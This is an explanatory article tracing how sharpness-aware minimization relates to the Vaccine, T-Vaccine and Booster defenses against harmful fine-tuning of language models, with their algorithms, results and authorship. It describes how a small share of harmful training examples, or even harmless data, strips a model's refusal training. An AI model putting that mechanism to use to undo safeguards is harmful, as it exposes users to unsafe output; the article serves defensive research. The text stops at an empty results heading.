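# Li Shen's sharpness-aware minimization research and the Vaccine, Booster and Panacea safety defenses

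## Sharpness-aware minimization, harmful fine-tuning and the authors of the defenses

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a method for training neural networks. Before each update, it shifts the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) a short way in the direction that raises the error fastest, then trains the network to keep the error low even there. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2020 to make image classifiers more accurate on new pictures. Li Shen, an optimization researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in Shenzhen, has since co-written several papers that build on it.

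From 2024 on, researchers used similar perturbations in work on the safety of large language models. Companies that sell access to these models train them to refuse dangerous requests, but a customer who trains a model further can undo that training with a small amount of harmful data. Three defenses, Vaccine, Booster and Panacea, use perturbations that follow a gradient, as SAM does. Shen is the corresponding author of Panacea but did not write the other two. How much each defense draws on SAM, and on Shen's research on it, depends on what it perturbs, which data it uses to compute the perturbation, and where its authors say the idea came from.

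### Harmful fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on new examples. A company that offers it as a service works in two stages. In the alignment stage, the company trains a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text but not to refuse anything, on harmful prompts paired with safe answers. In the fine-tuning stage, a user uploads examples of some task, such as film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative", and the company trains the aligned model on them. The company hosts the resulting model and is liable for its output.

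*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) assumes that a share p of the uploaded examples pair a harmful prompt with a harmful answer and that the remaining 1 − p are ordinary. *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) and *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) keep this setup and add the assumption that the provider cannot tell the harmful examples from the rest. The user need not be an attacker because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a dataset can contain unsafe material that its owner never noticed.

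All three papers report a harmful score (HS) and fine-tuning accuracy (FA). HS is the percentage of answers to malicious test prompts that a moderation model classifies as unsafe, so lower is better. FA is the accuracy on the user's own task, so higher is better. The Vaccine experiments use 500 malicious prompts from BeaverTails, a public collection of safe and unsafe question-and-answer pairs, and the Panacea experiments use 1,000. The training settings also differ, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

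In the Vaccine paper, Huang and colleagues measured how harmful data affect an SFT baseline, a Llama2-7B model with ordinary supervised safety training and no special defense. The user's task was to classify the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences.

| Share p of harmful examples | HS | FA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6 | 94.2 |
| 1% | 49.8 | 94.4 |
| 5% | 52.6 | 94.8 |
| 10% | 55.2 | 94.4 |
| 20% | 60.0 | 94.2 |

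The harmful score climbs while accuracy stays flat, so a provider who checks only whether the customer's task works will not notice the problem. As the first row shows, nearly half the answers were unsafe before any harmful example entered the data, so the attack itself accounts for about 11 points at p = 20%. This modest safety training still helps a good deal, since the same model without it scored 77.6 at p = 10%. Oddly, the model without safety training scored only 34.2 on clean data, lower than the aligned one, which is a reason not to treat HS as a pure measure of alignment.

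Two losses recur in the defenses. The alignment loss is the model's error on harmful prompts paired with safe answers, and it is low when the model has learned to refuse. The harmful loss, h, is the model's error on harmful prompts paired with harmful answers, and it is high when the model is unlikely to produce those answers.

A defender can act during the alignment stage, during the fine-tuning stage or after it. In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues prefer the alignment stage because the provider does the extra computation only once, whereas a defense at either later point adds computation to every user's request. The drawback is that the provider must prepare the model before seeing the user's data. Since the provider doesn't know how those data will change the weights, it makes sense to train the model against a harmful change that the provider constructs itself, and SAM already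 had a method for constructing one.

### The SAM step

Training adjusts a network's weights w to reduce a loss L(w), the average error on the training examples. Large networks have more weights than they need to fit their data, and many different settings of the weights reach a similarly low loss. At some of these settings, a slight change in the weights raises the loss steeply. At others, called flat minima, it raises the loss only a little. Research since the 1990s has linked flat minima to better performance on new data.

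Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, made flatness part of the training objective. Instead of L(w), they minimize the worst loss within a distance ρ of w:

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

Here ε is a perturbation of the weights, ‖ε‖ is its length (the L2 norm), and ρ is the perturbation radius. This is a min-max problem in which an inner step finds the perturbation that most increases the loss, and an outer step updates the weights to reduce that worst-case loss. The method is motivated by a theorem showing that, with high probability, the average loss over the distribution the training data came from is at most this worst-case training loss plus a term that grows with the size of the weights relative to ρ.

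Solving the inner step exactly is out of the question for a large network, so Foret and colleagues approximate it. For small ε, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + εᵀ∇L(w),

where ∇L(w) is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss along each weight. Only the second term depends on ε. Among all vectors of length ρ, the one that makes this product largest points the same way as the gradient, and therefore

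ε = ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖.

Substituting this ε into the expansion gives an objective of roughly L(w) + ρ‖∇L(w)‖, so SAM acts like ordinary training with a penalty on steepness. The penalty is zero at any exact minimum, sharp or flat, because the gradient is zero there. But training on small batches keeps the weights moving around the minimum, and the penalty is larger around a sharp minimum because the loss is steeper there.

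Each update takes two passes through the network. The first pass finds the gradient at the weights w, which the algorithm rescales to length ρ to get the shift ε. The second pass finds the gradient at w + ε. The algorithm then returns to w and takes a normal descent step with the second gradient. The objective's exact gradient has another term, involving second derivatives of the loss, because ε depends on w. Foret and colleagues drop this term to save computation. When they restored it in an early experiment, the results got worse. This surprised them, and they left it for later work.

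The effect is visible in a loss with two weights, L = ½(w₁² + 10w₂²), which is ten times as curved along w₂ as along w₁. The weights start at w = (3, 0.4), with ρ = 0.5.

- The loss at the start is ½(9 + 1.6) = 5.3.
- The gradient is (w₁, 10w₂) = (3, 4), which has length 5.
- The perturbation is ε = 0.5 × (3, 4)/5 = (0.3, 0.4).
- At the shifted point (3.3, 0.8) the loss is ½(10.89 + 6.4) = 8.645.
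- The gradient there is (3.3, 8).

Ordinary gradient descent moves against the gradient (3, 4), while SAM moves against (3.3, 8). SAM's gradient is only 10% larger in the gentle direction but twice as large in the steep one. With a learning rate of 0.05, ordinary descent arrives at (2.85, 0.2) and SAM at (2.835, 0), where the steep coordinate is already at its best value.

In the same example, the formula L + ρ‖∇L‖ predicts a worst loss of 5.3 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.8. The actual loss at the shifted point is higher by 0.845, because a first-order expansion ignores curvature. The worst point within the radius is near ε = (0.17, 0.47), where the loss is about 8.81, so the shifted point, computed from one gradient, captures most of the possible rise. The penalty reading is also accurate here, because the gradient of ρ‖∇L‖ at the starting point is exactly (0.3, 4), the difference between the two descent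 directions.

This bowl has a single minimum, so SAM has no flatter one to find. In real networks, SAM does seem to find flatter minima. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Foret and colleagues measured a largest curvature of about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it. One network's test error on CIFAR-10 also fell from 2.2% to 1.6% with SAM, even though the runs without it could use twice as many passes over the data, because SAM doubles the computation per pass.

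Another of their experiments is more relevant to bad training data. They flipped 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random, and accuracy on correctly labeled test images was 77.9% with SAM and 26.2% with ordinary training. The parallel with harmful fine-tuning is loose because SAM was running while the network learned from the bad labels. A provider who defends in the alignment stage finishes the special training before any bad data arrive, then uses ordinary training on the user's data.

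Foret and colleagues also mention a method closely related to theirs, Wei and Ma's "all-layer margin". It perturbs a network's activations, the values that pass from layer to layer, whereas SAM perturbs the weights. Vaccine later applied a similar idea to language models.

### Worst-case weights in adversarial training

Six months before SAM, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) proposed another method that trains against worst-case weights, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. AWP was meant to help defend against adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier go wrong. The usual defense, adversarial training, generates such images during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly, but the protection carries over poorly to new images. In one of their runs, the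 network resisted attacks on 84% of its training images but only 43% of test images.

Wu and colleagues noticed that this gap was smaller in networks whose loss was flat around the weights. They therefore perturbed the weights along with the images:

min over w of [ max over v of (1/n) Σᵢ max over xᵢ′ of ℓ(f at weights w + v, xᵢ′, yᵢ) ]

The innermost step picks the worst nearby version xᵢ′ of each image separately. The next step out picks a single weight perturbation v that is bad for the whole batch. As in SAM, the algorithm computes the training gradient at the shifted weights and then returns to the original weights.

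Without the image perturbation, AWP would differ from SAM mainly in how it limits the size of the weight perturbation. SAM sets one radius ρ for all weights together, while AWP limits each layer's perturbation to a fraction γ of the length of that layer's weights. Wu and colleagues scale the limit by layer because in many networks one can multiply a layer's weights by ten and divide the next layer's by ten without changing any output, so a fixed absolute distance means little. They also warn that flatness alone is not enough for robustness. Stopping training early gave the flattest loss of all the methods they compared, but not the best robustness on test images, because the network had not yet learned enough.

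Li Shen co-wrote a 2022 IJCAI conference paper in this line of work, *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022). Shen is the fourth of its seven authors and not the corresponding author. The first author, Chaojian Yu, did the work as an intern at JD Explore Academy in Beijing, where Shen then worked.

In the paper, Yu and colleagues tested how much weight perturbation benefits a network by training the same network with perturbation limits from zero to eight times a reference size. Small perturbations helped somewhat, but large ones markedly reduced robustness. The researchers attribute this to the network's limited capacity, since capacity used to withstand changes to its weights is not available to withstand attacks on its inputs. Next they sorted the adversarial images by loss and computed the weight perturbation from one group at a time. Perturbations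 computed from low-loss images, which the network already handled well, were enough to stop overfitting. Those computed from high-loss images did not stop it and lowered robustness.

Their method, robust weight perturbation (RWP), accordingly makes one change to AWP. An image contributes to the perturbation only while its loss is at or below a threshold c_min:

v ← v + ∇ᵥ (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ℓᵢ ≤ c_min] ℓᵢ

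The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. As v grows, the losses rise past the threshold and the images drop out one by one. The perturbation stops when no images are left or after a fixed number of steps. Early in training, most losses are already above c_min, so the method does not perturb the weights.

On CIFAR-10, test robustness was 52.3% with plain adversarial training, 55.5% with AWP and 58.6% with RWP. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, RWP's lead over AWP shrank to 0.3 points. The lead also depended on the attack. In a second CIFAR-10 comparison, RWP led by 4.3 points against PGD, the kind of attack that generates its training images, but by only 0.8 against a different attack. The choice of data for computing the perturbation seems the more durable part of the finding. The safety defenses also differ in this choice, with Vaccine using safe answers and Booster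 and Panacea using harmful ones.

### Who wrote the defenses

Li Shen is the corresponding author of Panacea and a co-author of T-Vaccine, a follow-up to Vaccine that perturbs selected layers to save memory. Shen did not write Vaccine or Booster. Everyone who wrote those two papers was at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Tiansheng Huang is the only person who worked on all four papers.

| Defense | Authors | Li Shen |
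|---|---|---|
| Vaccine (2024) | Tiansheng Huang, Sihao Hu, Ling Liu | Not an author |
| T-Vaccine (2024) | G. Liu, W. Lin, T. Huang, R. Mo, Q. Mu, L. Shen | Last author |
| Booster (2024) | Tiansheng Huang, Sihao Hu, Fatih Ilhan, Selim Furkan Tekin, Ling Liu | Not an author |
| Panacea (2025) | Yibo Wang, Tiansheng Huang, Li Shen and six others | Corresponding author |

Huang and Shen had worked together before any of these. The bibliography dblp, which numbers computer scientists who share a name, lists this Li Shen as *Li Shen 0008* and shows four joint papers with Huang from 2022 and 2023. All four concern federated learning, in which many devices train one model together without sharing their data.

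One of the four matters here because it contains a SAM step. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *FedSpeed*, present a federated training method, with Shen as corresponding author and Huang, by then at Georgia Tech, as third author. In federated learning each device trains its own copy of the model for a while, and a server averages the copies. When the devices hold different kinds of data, each copy overfits to its own, and the average suffers. FedSpeed counters this partly with terms that keep the copies close together and partly with an extra step uphill. At every local update the device does the following:

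1. It computes the gradient g₁ at its current weights x.
2. It moves uphill to x + ρg₁ and computes a second gradient g₂ there, on the same batch of data.
3. It descends along the mixture (1 − α)g₁ + αg₂, together with the terms that keep the copies close.

Sun and colleagues argue that this leads to flat minima because the mixture approximates the gradient of F(x) + β‖∇F(x)‖², the device's loss F plus a penalty on the squared length of its gradient. By Taylor expansion, the second gradient is about g₁ + ρHg₁, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, so the mixture is about g₁ + αρHg₁. Since Hg₁ is the gradient of ½‖∇F‖², the uphill step amounts to a penalty with β = αρ/2. Flatness also helps in this setting because averaging slightly different copies does less damage where the loss is flat.

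FedSpeed comes even closer to SAM in the experiments, where it divides the step size by the length of the gradient, as SAM does. The paper describes this choice as consistent with SAM. With α = 1, the mixture is g₂, and the uphill part of FedSpeed is then the SAM step. The uphill step improved accuracy modestly in a test on CIFAR-10, from 83.97% without it to 85.72% at the best step length. At twice that length, accuracy was 84.35%.

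AdaSAM, a 2024 paper in *Neural Networks* by Hao Sun, Li Shen and seven others, combines SAM with an adaptive learning rate and momentum. It is part of the same effort to improve SAM as a general training method and is not about AI safety.

dblp also lists a 2023 paper more closely related to security, which Shen wrote with Mingli Zhu and others, without Huang. It uses SAM to strengthen a defense against backdoors, the hidden triggers that an attacker can plant in a model. That defense uses fine-tuning to counter the attack, whereas in harmful fine-tuning the fine-tuning is itself the attack.

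FedSpeed shows that Huang knew the SAM step firsthand the year before Vaccine came out and had learned or practiced it with Shen, but it does not show that Vaccine grew out of that work. The Vaccine paper contains two pieces of evidence on this question. Huang and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar in form to SAM, citing FedSpeed, AdaSAM and two papers on a sparse variant of SAM, all of which Shen coauthored. In the acknowledgments, Huang thanks Divyesh Jadav of IBM Research for a discussion of the initial idea.

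## Vaccine and T-Vaccine: perturbing hidden embeddings during safety training

Vaccine changes only the alignment stage and needs no data beyond what ordinary safety training uses. The paper traces the design to a measurement of how fine-tuning changes a model internally.

### Harmful embedding drift

A language model processes text in layers, and the vector that one layer passes to the next is called a hidden embedding. In the Vaccine paper, Huang and colleagues ran the same alignment examples through a model before and after fine-tuning on user data and measured the L2 distance between the two sets of hidden embeddings. This distance, which they named harmful embedding drift, and the alignment loss both increased as the user data contained more harmful examples.

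Any fine-tuning causes some drift. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and fine-tuning changes W to W + V, the output changes from Wx to Wx + Vx, and Vx is the drift. The finding is that harmful data cause more drift.

Huang and colleagues conjecture that the drift breaks the alignment, because a shifted embedding may no longer carry the right information about the prompt. The timing is consistent with this. While the SFT baseline was training on user data, its drift began to climb at around step 1,000 and its alignment loss at around step 1,500. But the same weight changes cause both, and no experiment in the paper varies one while holding the other fixed.

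### The objective and the algorithm

Since drift amounts to adding a vector to a layer's output, Vaccine adds such vectors deliberately during safety training and trains the model to give the safe answer anyway. The objective is a min-max problem:

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w; ε₁, …, εₙ) ]

Here L is the alignment loss of an n-layer model in which layer l receives an embedding e and outputs f_l(e) + ε_l instead of f_l(e). The vector ε concatenates all the ε_l, so ρ limits their combined length.

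A first-order expansion makes the inner step solvable, as it does in SAM. If g_l is the gradient of the alignment loss with respect to layer l's hidden embedding, then

L(w; ε₁, …, εₙ) ≈ L(w; 0, …, 0) + Σ_l ε_lᵀ g_l,

and the perturbation that raises this the most is

ε_l = ρ g_l / √(‖g₁‖² + … + ‖gₙ‖²).

The denominator is the joint length of all the layers' gradients, so it is the same for every layer. Suppose a model has two layers whose gradients have lengths 3 and 4, and ρ = 2. The joint length is 5, so the layers receive perturbations of length 1.2 and 1.6, which together have length 2. The layer with more effect on the loss gets the larger perturbation. Normalizing each layer separately would lose that difference, because both perturbations would have length 2.

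One training step goes as follows:

1. Run a batch of harmful prompts and safe answers through the model and back, to get g_l at every layer.
2. Compute every ε_l from the formula.
3. Run the same batch again, adding ε_l to the output of each layer, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
4. Update the weights with that gradient.

### Comparison with SAM

| | SAM | Vaccine |
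|---|---|---|
| Inner step | Highest loss within L2 radius ρ | Highest loss within L2 radius ρ |
| What moves | All the weights | The hidden embeddings of all layers |
| Perturbation | Gradient over the weights, rescaled to length ρ | Gradient over the embeddings, rescaled to length ρ |
| Second pass | At shifted weights, which the algorithm then restores | At the original weights, with shifted embeddings |
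| Aim | Accuracy on new data | Low alignment loss after someone else's training |

Vaccine is closer to SAM than it appears in the table. As written, the formula uses the same ε for every example, so adding ε_l to a layer's output is the same as shifting a bias, a constant vector that many network layers add to their output. Vaccine's objective is therefore equivalent to giving each layer an extra bias fixed at zero and letting SAM perturb only those biases.

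The more important difference from SAM is the purpose of the shift. SAM shifts an image classifier's weights during training only to find flat minima, and nobody expects them to shift in use. Vaccine shifts the hidden embeddings to simulate the drift that the provider expects the user's data to cause. The simulation is imperfect because Vaccine trains against the shift that raises the loss most, to a first-order approximation, and real drift may go in another direction.

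The effect of the perturbation radius ρ fits this account. When Huang and colleagues raised ρ from 0.01 to 10, the alignment loss at the first step of user fine-tuning rose from 0.0040 to 0.0077, but the loss at the last step fell from 0.0437 to 0.0089. The model trained with larger perturbations was slightly worse at the safe answers at first, but it retained them much better during fine-tuning.

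### What the paper says about its origins

Huang and colleagues write that Vaccine's algorithm has "a similar form with FGSM" and SAM. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014, makes an adversarial image in one step by moving every pixel a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. Vaccine also perturbs values that pass through the network, but it rescales the gradient by its L2 norm, as SAM does.

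For SAM, the sentence cites Foret and colleagues as well as Shen's four papers. The reference list contains no paper on AWP.

A remark that two methods have a similar form is weaker evidence of influence than a statement that one grew out of the other. Anyone who limits a perturbation by its L2 norm and expands the loss to first order will get a rescaled gradient, even without knowing about SAM. An appendix to the paper gives an example of how easily such similarities arise. Huang and colleagues say there that latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues developed at about the same time, solves exactly the same min-max problem as Vaccine. Unlike Vaccine, it finds its perturbation in several steps instead of one and acts after the attack instead of before.

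Huang and colleagues don't mention SAM when they explain where the idea for Vaccine came from. They say their findings on drift inspired the method. In the conclusion, they add that they were guided by conditions Rosati and colleagues proposed for defenses of this kind, although that work appeared after Vaccine's first preprint. The acknowledgments don't describe the discussion with Divyesh Jadav of IBM. Given the earlier work on FedSpeed, Huang probably had SAM in mind while developing the algorithm, but the citations don't confirm this.

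Other researchers have also noticed the resemblance to SAM. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, discuss Vaccine and Booster alongside SAM and AWP as methods that perturb weights. This is inaccurate for Vaccine, whose weights don't change during the second pass. Wu and colleagues' own defense perturbs hidden embeddings while the model trains on user data. They call it "conceptually related" to SAM's mechanism, which is slightly more than the Vaccine paper says about its own method.

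### Vaccine's results

On the film-review task (SST2) with Llama2-7B, Vaccine had an average harmful score of 46.44, compared with 53.24 for the SFT baseline, across five proportions of harmful data from 0% to 20%. Its fine-tuning accuracy averaged 93.4, compared with 94.4 for SFT.

Most of that 6.8-point advantage existed without an attack. On clean user data, Vaccine scored 42.4 and the baseline 48.6. With 5% harmful examples, Vaccine's score was only 0.4 points higher than on clean data and the baseline's was 4.0 points higher, which is the resistance the method is designed to provide. With 20%, however, the increases were 14.2 points for Vaccine and 11.4 for the baseline. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit shrinks when more of the data is harmful and reply that a provider's ordinary screening would catch such data more easily.

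They also replaced the gradient-based perturbation with random Gaussian noise to test whether its direction matters. At ρ = 5, the gradient version had a harmful score of 46.2 and an accuracy of 92.8. Moderate noise gave a harmful score of 53.6 and an accuracy of 69.6. Very strong noise lowered the harmful score to 16.6, but accuracy fell to 46.6, no better than guessing on a task with two possible answers. No noise level beat any gradient setting on both measures.

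The second pass roughly doubles training time, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds per step on Llama2-7B, but barely changes memory use. An accelerated version computes a perturbation only every 100 steps and trains normally in between. It took 2% longer than ordinary training and had a harmful score of 51.0, compared with 50.4 for full Vaccine and 59.2 for the baseline.

In the same experiment, a version that perturbs only every 10,000 steps scored 53.2, six points better than the baseline. This result is harder to accept because safety training takes 20,000 steps at the paper's default settings (2,000 examples, batches of 5, 50 passes through the data), so this version perturbs only about twice. Either two perturbed steps provide most of the benefit or the scores vary by several points from run to run, and the paper reports no error bars.

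### Sparse SAM

Two of the SAM papers that Vaccine cites are about perturbing fewer weights. In *Make Sharpness-Aware Minimization Stronger*, Mi, Shen and colleagues (2022) ask, "Do we need to calculate perturbations for all parameters?" Shen is the corresponding author. The authors observed that for most weights the SAM gradient differs little from the ordinary one, but they used a generous threshold, counting any difference smaller than the ordinary gradient itself as small.

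Sparse SAM multiplies the usual perturbation by a mask m, a list with a 1 for each weight to perturb and a 0 for each weight to leave alone:

ε = ρ (∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖) ⊙ m,

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Mi and colleagues offer two ways to choose the mask, both of which update it at intervals during training:

- **Fisher information.** For each weight, the algorithm averages the squared gradient of the log-probability of the correct label over a sample of training images. The weights with the highest averages get a 1.
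- **Dynamic sparse training.** The algorithm starts from a random mask. At each update it drops the perturbed weights with the smallest gradients and adds the same number of others at random.

They perturbed between 1% and 50% of the weights. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, accuracy was 76.67% with ordinary training and 77.25% with SAM. Perturbing half the weights gave 77.31% with the Fisher mask and 77.25% with the dynamic one. Perturbing a tenth gave 76.74% and 77.00%, respectively. On the smaller CIFAR-100, a large network was more accurate with half the weights perturbed (85.16%) than with all of them (84.20%).

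The 2022 paper only estimates the savings in computation. Mi, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Investigation of Sparse Perturbed Sharpness-Aware Minimization Optimizer*, measured a speedup of about 1.2 times over SAM, using a mask pattern that the hardware can exploit. A random mask reached 77.08% accuracy on ImageNet, so most of SAM's benefit remains even when the weights aren't chosen carefully. But when the dynamic method dropped the weights with the largest gradients instead of the smallest, accuracy was 76.68%, no better than without SAM.

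### T-Vaccine

In *Targeted Vaccine*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) asked whether Vaccine needs to perturb every layer of the model. They varied how many layers of Llama2-7B they perturbed, starting from the first. The harmful score was 14.60 with about 20 layers perturbed and 23.75 with all 32, so perturbing the last layers made the defense worse.

Trying every combination of layers is impractical, so T-Vaccine estimates each layer's importance from harmful data:

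1. Every 200 steps, it runs harmful prompts with harmful answers through the model and measures the length s_l of the loss gradient at each layer's hidden embedding.
2. It gives layer l the sampling probability p_l = s_l / Σ s.
3. At every step it draws 8 layers at random with these probabilities and freezes the rest.
4. It performs Vaccine's two passes on the 8 layers, using safe answers, and updates only those layers.

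The harmful examples, 200 in all, affect only which layers the method picks. The perturbation itself still comes from the alignment loss.

Liu and colleagues compared harmful scores on the film-review task:

| Share p of harmful examples | SFT baseline | Vaccine | T-Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 14.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 30.9 | 23.8 | 15.0 |
| 20% | 71.9 | 45.7 | 30.3 |
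| 40% | 79.2 | 59.9 | 48.3 |

The average was 19.76 for T-Vaccine and 27.95 for Vaccine, with fine-tuning accuracy of 91.96 and 91.56, respectively. T-Vaccine reduced peak memory from 34.25 to 23.45 gigabytes, which fits on a 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card. Much of this saving comes from freezing layers, because their gradients don't need to be stored.

This experiment is also better evidence for the original Vaccine than the results in its own paper. All the models here start out almost perfectly safe, perhaps because the alignment data are different, so the gaps between them at higher shares reflect resistance to the attack rather than differences in initial safety.

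The scores are noisy. T-Vaccine's harmful score varied between 10.6 and 19.8, with no clear trend, as Liu and colleagues raised ρ from 1 to 6. Still, T-Vaccine beat Vaccine at all five shares and on two other tasks, news classification (9.6 against 27.5) and school mathematics (18.0 against 34.3).

T-Vaccine and sparse SAM share a premise, that perturbing everything is wasteful and can even be harmful. In the details they differ:

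| | Sparse SAM | T-Vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | Individual weights | Hidden embeddings of whole layers |
| How many | 1% to 50% of the weights | 8 of 32 layers per step |
| Data for the choice | Ordinary training data | Harmful prompts and answers |
| Length of the perturbation | Usually below ρ, because the mask removes part of it | ρ, because the method rescales over the chosen layers |
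| Everything else | Still trains | Stays frozen for that step |

T-Vaccine does not cite sparse SAM, or any other SAM paper, even though Shen is its last author. Liu and colleagues credit the idea that gradient length indicates importance to a 2020 paper on sparse training by Evci and colleagues, which the sparse SAM papers also cite. They also discuss two methods that save memory by training a sample of the layers at a time. Shen could have carried the similar idea over from sparse SAM, but nothing in the paper shows that he did.

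The Vaccine paper suggests sparsification as one way to make Vaccine more efficient, citing two federated-learning papers that Huang wrote with Shen and others.

### Ordinary SAM as a safety defense

Neither paper uses ordinary SAM as a baseline. No one appears to have published the obvious comparison, which would perturb the weights instead of the embeddings on the same prompts and safe answers. It is therefore unknown whether Vaccine defends better by perturbing embeddings than it would by perturbing weights.

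The closest test applies SAM after safety training, during fine-tuning. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on harmless data using adaptive SAM, a variant that adjusts the perturbation to the scale of the weights. After ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, models that had refused nearly every harmful request complied with up to 85.7% of them. Adaptive SAM reduced this early loss of refusals, but its protection weakened as the amount of data grew.

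Some of their measurements cast doubt on SAM as an alignment-stage defense too. Ordinary safety training had already made the loss on refusals roughly 100 times flatter in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then made it 11 times sharper in the last layer. If flatness disappears that quickly, adding more beforehand may not help much.

Guo and colleagues also locate the damage in the final layers, whereas Liu and colleagues found that perturbing those layers was counterproductive. These findings don't strictly conflict, since the first concerns weights after harmless fine-tuning and the second concerns embeddings during safety training. But they cast doubt on Liu and colleagues' description of the last layers as irrelevant to safety.

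In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) try to flatten the harmful loss with respect to the weights during the alignment stage. Their perturbation moves the weights in the direction that lowers this loss, toward harmful answers, whereas SAM applied to safe answers would move them in the direction that raises the alignment loss.

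## Booster: limiting what one harmful training step can achieve

Vaccine's safety training uses only safe answers. In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues argue that this may not be enough to counter the attack. They assume that the provider also has harmful prompts paired with harmful answers, which are available in public collections such as BeaverTails. The provider can use these pairs to carry out a small part of the attack during safety training and prepare the model for it.

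### Harmful perturbation

Each fine-tuning step moves the weights slightly against the gradient of the loss on some of the user's examples. When those examples are harmful, Huang and colleagues call the step a harmful perturbation.

To see what harmful training steps do, the Booster researchers fine-tuned an aligned model on only harmful examples and, in a separate run, on only film reviews. Training on the harmful examples steadily raised the model's harmful score and lowered its harmful loss, both on those examples and on harmful examples outside the training set. Training on film reviews barely changed the harmful score and slightly raised the harmful loss.

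Huang and colleagues conclude that harmful perturbation is the root cause of lost alignment, but their experiment can't support a claim that strong. Training on harmful answers predictably makes harmful answers more likely. The more useful finding is that the effect extends to harmful prompts outside the training data. Film reviews are only one kind of harmless data, and Guo and colleagues found that other kinds can destroy a model's refusals.

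### The objective and the algorithm

A provider who can't tell harmful examples from ordinary ones can't prevent harmful steps. Booster tries to make each step achieve less, by minimizing

f(w) + λ [ h(w) − h(w − α ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖) ]

Here f is the alignment loss and h is the harmful loss. The bracket measures how much h would fall after one training step of length α on harmful data, and λ sets the weight of this drop relative to the alignment loss.

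One training step goes as follows:

1. Run a batch of harmful prompts with safe answers through the model and compute ∇f(w).
2. Run a batch of harmful prompts with harmful answers and compute ∇h(w).
3. Move the weights a distance α against ∇h(w), to a point w′, and compute ∇h(w′) on the same harmful batch.
4. Return to w and descend along ∇f(w) + λ(∇h(w) − ∇h(w′)).

This is an approximation of the objective's gradient. Because w′ depends on w, the chain rule multiplies ∇h(w′) by a matrix containing second derivatives of h, which take too much computation for a large model. Huang and colleagues treat the matrix as constant, and it drops out. SAM makes a similar simplification.

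The three passes lengthen safety training from 0.54 to 1.86 hours in their tests and add about 8.5 gigabytes of memory.

Booster's bracket gives no incentive to simply push the harmful loss h as high as possible, since adding a constant to h everywhere leaves the bracket unchanged. TAR, a defense that Tamirisa and colleagues released about a month before Booster, does reward a high harmful loss after a simulated attack. When Huang and colleagues tried a similar term, the harmful loss exploded until the model answered every prompt by repeating a single word.

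### Uphill and downhill steps

SAM and Booster both shift the weights a fixed distance along a gradient and compute a second gradient at the new point. SAM shifts them to raise the loss that training is meant to lower, while Booster shifts them to lower the harmful loss, as an attacker's training would.

Huang and colleagues write Booster as a single minimization in which a fixed formula gives the shift, so it isn't a min-max problem in that form either. One could recast it as min-max by looking for the shift within α that lowers h the most, since Booster's step is the first-order solution to that problem, but they don't. When they combine Booster with Vaccine, they write a maximum over Vaccine's perturbation, but Booster's term doesn't include that maximum.

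The connection with SAM is clearer after a first-order expansion. For small α,

h(w) − h(w − α ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖) ≈ α‖∇h(w)‖,

so Booster adds roughly λα‖∇h‖ to the alignment loss. SAM adds roughly ρ‖∇L‖ to its training loss. Booster therefore flattens the harmful loss, in the sense of making it less steep. This reading follows from the algebra and is not one that Huang and colleagues spell out, though they do write in an appendix of making the harmful loss landscape "smoother".

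Let h be the two-weight loss from the earlier SAM example, h = ½(w₁² + 10w₂²), with w = (3, 0.4) and α = 0.5.

- The gradient is (3, 4), so the simulated step leads to (2.7, 0).
- The harmful loss falls from 5.3 to 3.645, a drop of 1.655.
- The gradient at the new point is (2.7, 0).
- The gradient of Booster's term is (3, 4) − (2.7, 0) = (0.3, 4), which training descends after multiplying it by λ.

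SAM's uphill step from the same point also changed the gradient by (0.3, 4). SAM applied to h would descend the original gradient plus this difference, which would lower the loss and flatten it. Booster leaves out the original gradient because descending it would make the model better at harmful answers.

As with SAM, this difference equals the gradient of the steepness penalty, which here is α‖∇h‖. Restoring the dropped matrix would make the gradient about (0.47, 2.70), so in this example the simplified algorithm follows the steepness penalty rather than the objective it was derived from.

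Curvature makes the rise from SAM's step larger than the first-order estimate of 2.5, and it makes the drop from Booster's step smaller than that estimate by the same amount.

In the bowl, the slopes are gentlest near the bottom, so a small step against (0.3, 4) lowers h as well as its slope. A similar effect may explain what Huang and colleagues call a "strange phenomenon". Over 10,000 steps, ordinary safety training raised the harmful loss from 1.582 to 3.920, while Booster raised it only to 1.736, though both models had learned the safe answers almost perfectly. Huang and colleagues conjecture that smoothing the harmful loss changes how much refusal training affects it.

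Booster's model therefore starts fine-tuning closer to producing harmful answers than the ordinary model, but its harmful loss falls more slowly. After 2,000 steps on user data with 10% harmful examples, the ordinary model's harmful loss was well below Booster's.

### Booster's results

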